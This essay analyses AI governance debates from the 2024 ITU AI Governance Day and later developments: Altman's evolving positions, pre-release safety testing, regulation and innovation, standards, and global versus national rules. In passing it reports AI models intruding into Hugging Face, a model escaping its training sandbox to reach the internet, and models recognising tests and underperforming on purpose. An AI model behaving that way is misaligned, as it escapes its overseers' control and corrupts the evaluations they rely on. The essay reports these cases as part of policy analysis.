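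Altman had been vague on this point before. In 2023, he, Sutskever and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but added that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman may have had good reasons for keeping quiet in Geneva, but after eight years the idea still had no public design.

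Altman was more forthcoming about the United Nations. Thompson brought up an idea from one of Altman's podcast appearances, in which everyone on earth tells an AI system their preferences and the system helps turn them into better decisions. Altman said it would be a great project for the UN to start discussing how to collect "the alignment set of humanity", including where the defaults and limits of AI behaviour should lie and how far users could move them. As a first step he cited OpenAI's Model Spec, published a few weeks earlier, which sets out how its models should behave. With such a document, people can tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice, and argue about the choice.

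The scheme could handle many disagreements by letting users change the defaults, but not the harder disputes over the outer limits. It would also give people a much smaller say than the elected board would, because they could tell ChatGPT how to behave but not decide whether OpenAI should build the next model. The company would remain free to ignore whatever the UN collected. When Thompson asked whether the AI companies would lead the remaking of the social contract, Altman said no, society would decide. The day before, Bogdan-Martin had warned that too few held power over AI, and nothing Altman offered in Geneva would have bound his company to share that power.

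### His forecasts

Altman expected the first clear benefit of AI to be productivity, starting with software developers, and thought it had already arrived. He was right about the direction, and his forecast now looks modest. He also predicted progress on things people didn't expect to be possible, and in November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

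Among the harms, Altman singled out cybersecurity as something that "could be quite a problem". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a spate of hacks in which attackers used AI or probably did. In Geneva, Altman had spoken of harms from people using the tools. By 2026, his company also had to deal with intrusions by its own models, including one into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cites that incident in a passage on risks that do not begin with malicious humans.

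Altman expected that in three years, the period Thompson had asked about, there would be hundreds or thousands of large language models, of which perhaps 10 or 20 would get much of the usage and the most resources. This guess, which runs to May 2027, is harder to score because he did not say what share of usage he meant or whether two versions of one model count separately. He also expected China to have its own model, which was a safe prediction because Chinese companies already offered several.

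### What has changed since

In April 2026 Altman still defended iterative deployment, and *Our principles* repeats that society and technology "co-evolve". But he now added that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also wanted to err towards caution when uncertain and relax constraints as evidence came in. Three days later Thompson released a second interview, recorded at OpenAI's offices. After the introduction, The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026) turns to whether understanding of AI is keeping pace with its power, much the same question as in Geneva. Thompson and Altman also discussed OpenAI's pledge to "stop competing and start assisting" a rival project that gets close to AGI, and why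 Altman thought no project had reached that point.

The larger shift came in September 2026, when Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements but said OpenAI need not wait for one. He wrote that the industry's older safety frameworks had concentrated on the release of finished models. OpenAI now wrote explicit safety cases, meaning reasoned arguments that a step is safe enough, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. This fills a gap in his Geneva position, because the public's experience with a model cannot reveal dangers that arise before its release. Such a danger arose that same month, when OpenAI paused training after a model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached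 the internet.

He also said that shifting focus to safety would have a downside but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Harris. If a company can shift its focus to safety and accept losses elsewhere, it can distinguish safety from its other work well enough to budget for each.

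On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal was meant for every leading laboratory. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes has a point about limits that move, but a duty to demonstrate safety first is a real restriction if someone other than the developer judges the demonstration. It is also the kind of trigger Altman's 2024 advice lacked, a rule that governments can write now without knowing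 what the technology will look like later.

Who would do the judging depends partly on OpenAI's governance, which has also changed. The company set up a Safety and Security Committee in the week of the Geneva interview. The committee, headed by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, now has the final say on releasing new models, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that left the original nonprofit in control of a new for-profit company. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the two boards are almost identical, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. These directors have to put the mission first on the nonprofit's board while investors press them for returns on the company's.

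One of those two is Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined in September 2026 and also sits on the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Altman had asked his audience in Geneva to judge OpenAI by its actions, but outsiders then had few ways to check them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

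The public still does not elect anyone to OpenAI's board. The closest OpenAI has come to the promise in the *New Yorker* is its agreement with the two state attorneys general, who are elected, but only by voters in their own states.

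## Where the speakers disagreed, and the evidence since

Bogdan-Martin and Altman did not debate each other in Geneva, but other speakers at AI Governance Day argued about much the same issues. The ITU report on the day links short quotations from them with summaries, so it shows what each speaker wanted more clearly than how they answered one another.

### Whether developers must show safety before release

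Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, wanted AI to be held to safety standards similar to those for aircraft and medicines. A manufacturer needs an airworthiness certificate before selling an aircraft, and a drug company has to run extensive clinical trials before selling a medicine. He accepted that similar rigour would be harder to apply to AI because deep-learning models are largely "black boxes". He also cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that despite all the industry's work on safety, Chernobyl happened and "ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry".

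That is an exaggeration, since some 400 reactors still run. But one accident can turn the public against a whole industry, including companies that had no part in it, so AI developers have their own reasons to want strict rules for their rivals. The example also slightly weakens Russell's other two, because if Chernobyl happened despite all that effort, a duty to show that something is safe does not guarantee that it is.

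Lane Dilg, OpenAI's head of strategic partnerships, said on the same panel that her company considered innovation and safety "inextricably intertwined". She cited its staged releases, evaluations of capabilities and risks, and new safety committee. She also said OpenAI would build C2PA, a standard for recording where digital content comes from, into its video generator before deploying it, a condition for release that the company had set for itself. She and Russell both wanted tests before release, but differed mainly on who should decide whether the results were good enough.

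Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence raised a harder problem for Russell. She called red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, "an inexact science". Nobody knew how many people it took or when they had finished. An aviation authority can calculate the load a wing must bear, but a regulator who demanded proof of safety from an AI company in 2024 would have had to accept a weak test or approve nothing.

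Two years later, a panel of 40 experts supported both of them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes Russell's comparison with medicines and aircraft, and concludes that without such independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers design most of the evaluations, and government experts see mainly the data developers choose to share. But the panel also found that tests had become harder to trust, because models may have memorised the answers, may recognise that someone is testing them, and may do badly on purpose.

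American states have since passed laws that require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as the first in any state.

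None of these duties is equivalent to an airworthiness certificate, because a developer that has published its framework can release a model without anyone's permission, and an annual audit may come months later. The EU's rules come closer to certification for some products. Juha Heikkilä, the European Commission's adviser for AI, told the Geneva audience that national bodies would check high-risk systems before they reached the market, but the AI Act lets the makers of many such systems, including most hiring software, assess their own compliance.

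In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The employees' doubts are not test results, but they know more about the models than any regulator does. Their doubts fit badly with Dilg's assurance that progress and safety advance together.

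Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which also points to a gap in Russell's analogy. Russell's certificates apply at the point of sale, and an unsold aircraft in a hangar endangers few people. An unreleased AI model can still do harm, as OpenAI learned in September when one escaped its sandbox during training. A certificate for AI would therefore have to come before release, perhaps before a company trains a model or uses it on its own systems.

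Independent evaluators, such as those OpenAI admitted in November, could settle part of this dispute by writing down before each release what they expect a model to do, then comparing this with what happens afterwards. Russell's certificate would be practical if their predictions were good. Otherwise, governments would have to decide whether to accept the risk of letting companies build models that nobody can test properly.

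### Whether regulation holds innovation back

Emma Theofelus, Namibia's minister of information and communication technology, wanted a balance in which regulation "actually sparks innovation". The ITU's account gives no example from her, but Niraj Verma, an Indian telecommunications official, came close to one when he said an AI safety institute would give India's many start-ups guidelines to follow. Heikkilä made the same argument, saying that people will not take up AI without trust, and that without uptake there are no benefits.

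Speaking about open models, Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy policy, warned against "a kind of blanket approach to regulation". Meta published its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, but not the training data, and she said that openness was a spectrum. A law that ignored such differences might put the same duties on a student who adapts a model as on the company that trained it. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation wanted to place the burden "upstream", on those best equipped to handle it, which often means companies like Meta.

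Claybaugh's warning is compatible with what Theofelus said, because neither named a rule the other would have rejected. Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations, did not argue for a blanket law either. He said that countries have no single law for engines, but regulate drivers, infrastructure and the effects on people. New York's revenue threshold partly meets Claybaugh's objection because it exempts the student.

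Heikkilä's argument about trust fits poorly with how consumers have behaved, since they took up AI without waiting for regulators to reassure them. The United Nations panel says more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users in two months, well before the EU had an AI Act. The panel adds that users often mistake confident language for reliability, and that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. His claim may hold better for organisations, because the panel lists uncertainty about risks as an obstacle to adoption, along with high upfront costs, resistance to change and the difficulty of finding a good use.

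In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world, including Europe, 13. Europe's small share is weak evidence that its laws hold back AI development, because China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and still came second, while most countries without any AI law produced no notable model. Computing power fits the ranking at least as well as regulation does, with 75 per cent of the capacity of the largest known clusters in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere.

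Privacy law provides better evidence that rules can hold back innovation. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied the Google Play store before and after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. The effect is large, but the study covers phone apps under a different law, and a count of apps does not measure how much privacy users gained.

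Empirical research has not settled the matter for AI. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found the evidence that they work "thin". A useful study would follow one kind of product, such as hiring software, in several countries that introduced duties at different times. It would have to measure new companies, customers' purchases and harm to job applicants together, because counting only companies would miss any harm the duties prevented.

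### Whether standards can put principles into practice

Bogdan-Martin's first remedy, technical standards, works only if someone can measure what a standard requires. The ITU's report describes an obstacle it calls the "AI governance paradox". People often complain that laws lag behind technology, but technology also lags behind laws, because the tools for monitoring, checking and controlling AI systems are not good enough to enforce what legislators want. If a parliament bans unfair algorithms, for example, its inspectors need a way to tell which algorithms are unfair.

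The heads of the three international standards bodies were more confident. Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standardization work, said that laws set rules and standards supply practical tools for upholding them. His example was service quality in telecommunications, where regulators and companies had agreed on what to measure. Sergio Mujica of ISO cited a video compression standard that won an Emmy. Both examples come from fields where engineers already knew how to measure success, for instance by checking whether a call drops or a video file shrinks. No comparable measure exists for whether a model will deceive its user.

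The ITU's list of missing tools had eight entries. Most of them are still missing:

| Missing in May 2024 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear ways to define and implement fairness | Still missing, and partly a political choice |
| Robust privacy protection in language models | No general solution |
| A way to learn whether a developer used one's data, and to what effect | Missing for proprietary models; easier where developers publish their training data |
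| Verification that someone is training a large model | Early; regulators rely mostly on what developers tell them |
| Reliable evaluation of safety, ethics and reliability | Still missing, and harder now that models can recognise tests |
| Security for model weights | Hard to judge from outside; irrelevant once a developer publishes the weights |
| Dependable limits on what a model produces | Still imperfect; the United Nations panel calls even proprietary developers' means of preventing misuse insufficient |
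| Detection of AI-made content | Better for labelled content, still difficult for the rest |

The entries on training runs and on weights are the least certain, because companies keep much relevant information secret. The ITU had been fairly hopeful about checking computing power. Training a leading model takes months on specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of energy, so cloud companies could keep records and verify what their customers were doing. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the US executive order that had obliged developers to report their largest training runs.

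In a paper for a UN commission, the ITU (2025) lists an AI standards summit with ISO and the IEC in New Delhi in 2024 and a second planned for Seoul in December 2025. The three bodies and others also produced two publications on multimedia authenticity, which are directly relevant to the last gap in the table. Much of the other work in the paper concerns networks, energy use, smart cities and farming rather than the safety of frontier models.

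At AI Governance Day, the moderator asked the three organisations' leaders whether their partnership was coordinating AI standards effectively. All of them said yes, as could be expected of leaders judging their own partnership. A shared database now brings together AI standards from seven organisations. The ITU has also launched a group on identity and trust for AI agents, according to *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026). Onoe wrote that automated traffic had passed half of all internet traffic much sooner than anyone expected, and that standards "need to keep pace".

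Some standards avoid the measurement problem by describing how a company should work. Mujica recommended ISO's management standard for AI, which covers risks and the division of responsibilities. Such a standard can make a careless company better organised, but the company could follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model. The UN panel criticises existing instruments for the same reason. Some have no measurement tools and others measure only inputs such as spending or training courses, so governance risks "becoming symbolic".

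A fair way to test a safety standard would be to have several laboratories apply it to the same model. If they reached different verdicts, the standard would not be ready for use in law. Even if they agreed, regulators would also need to know whether models that pass cause fewer incidents than those that fail.

### Whether the rules should be global or national

Theofelus wanted countries to agree on a framework "that would work for the majority" and then tailor it at home, because she thought a collection of unrelated frameworks would be confusing. In Namibia, which has about 3 million people spread over an area twice the size of California, she preferred to add AI safety to the work of existing bodies rather than create new ones. She also disliked the name "AI safety institute" because it implied a threat.

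Hiroshi Yoshida, a Japanese vice-minister, said governance frameworks should be interoperable without every country having to do the same thing. He and Theofelus both left room for national differences, but she wanted the common part first, whereas he was content to connect rules that countries had written separately. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, was more impatient than either. According to the ITU, his advice not to wait for treaties was part of a call to develop AI "pragmatically", at the speed of the technology. That is sensible for standards and training, but less convincing for a danger that crosses borders, because what one country considers pragmatic may cause an accident in another.

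The UN has since set up much of the framework for a common approach. In 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. The panel may describe the evidence but not prescribe policy, and it cannot cover military AI. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science could not currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as its capabilities grow.

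The ITU held its governance day again on 10 July 2025, as the AI Governance Dialogue. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) report in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* that 53 UN entities helped to organise it. Their summary set out "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", which the ITU offered as possible input for the UN's dialogue. That dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit, so the week's main governance event was now the General Assembly's. Its next session will be in New York in May 2027.

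Attendance at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was high. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Participants differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, but the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* identifies access to technology as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. Participants also called for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The ITU had given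 its 2024 event the subtitle "From Principles to Implementation".

The consensus did not hold. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted on a draft that would endorse the UN as a place for countries to discuss non-military AI. The United States and the EU objected. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), 79 countries voted for the draft, 57 voted against and 47 abstained. Only 43 per cent of participating countries supported a text about convening discussions, and one that restricted companies would presumably be harder to pass.

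American opposition is the larger obstacle, since so much of the industry is American. In June 2026 the Trump administration rejected a global governance framework and urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In November, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) quoted the president telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

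So far, events have matched Lamanauskas's prediction more closely than anyone's preferred design. California, New York and Illinois legislated without waiting for a treaty or the federal government. Yoshida's compatible rules have not appeared either. The UN panel found that some countries' AI laws contradict each other and that jurisdictions lack comparable evaluation standards. Japan and its partners could try his idea without the UN by accepting each other's safety test results.

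Such an arrangement would do little for Namibia unless Namibia could also use the results. According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most UN members depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. A government gains little from writing its own rules if it cannot check whether anyone follows them. A common framework would not by itself give governments that ability, but shared evaluators might. They would be easier to set up inside existing institutions, as Theofelus wanted, than in each of 193 countries.
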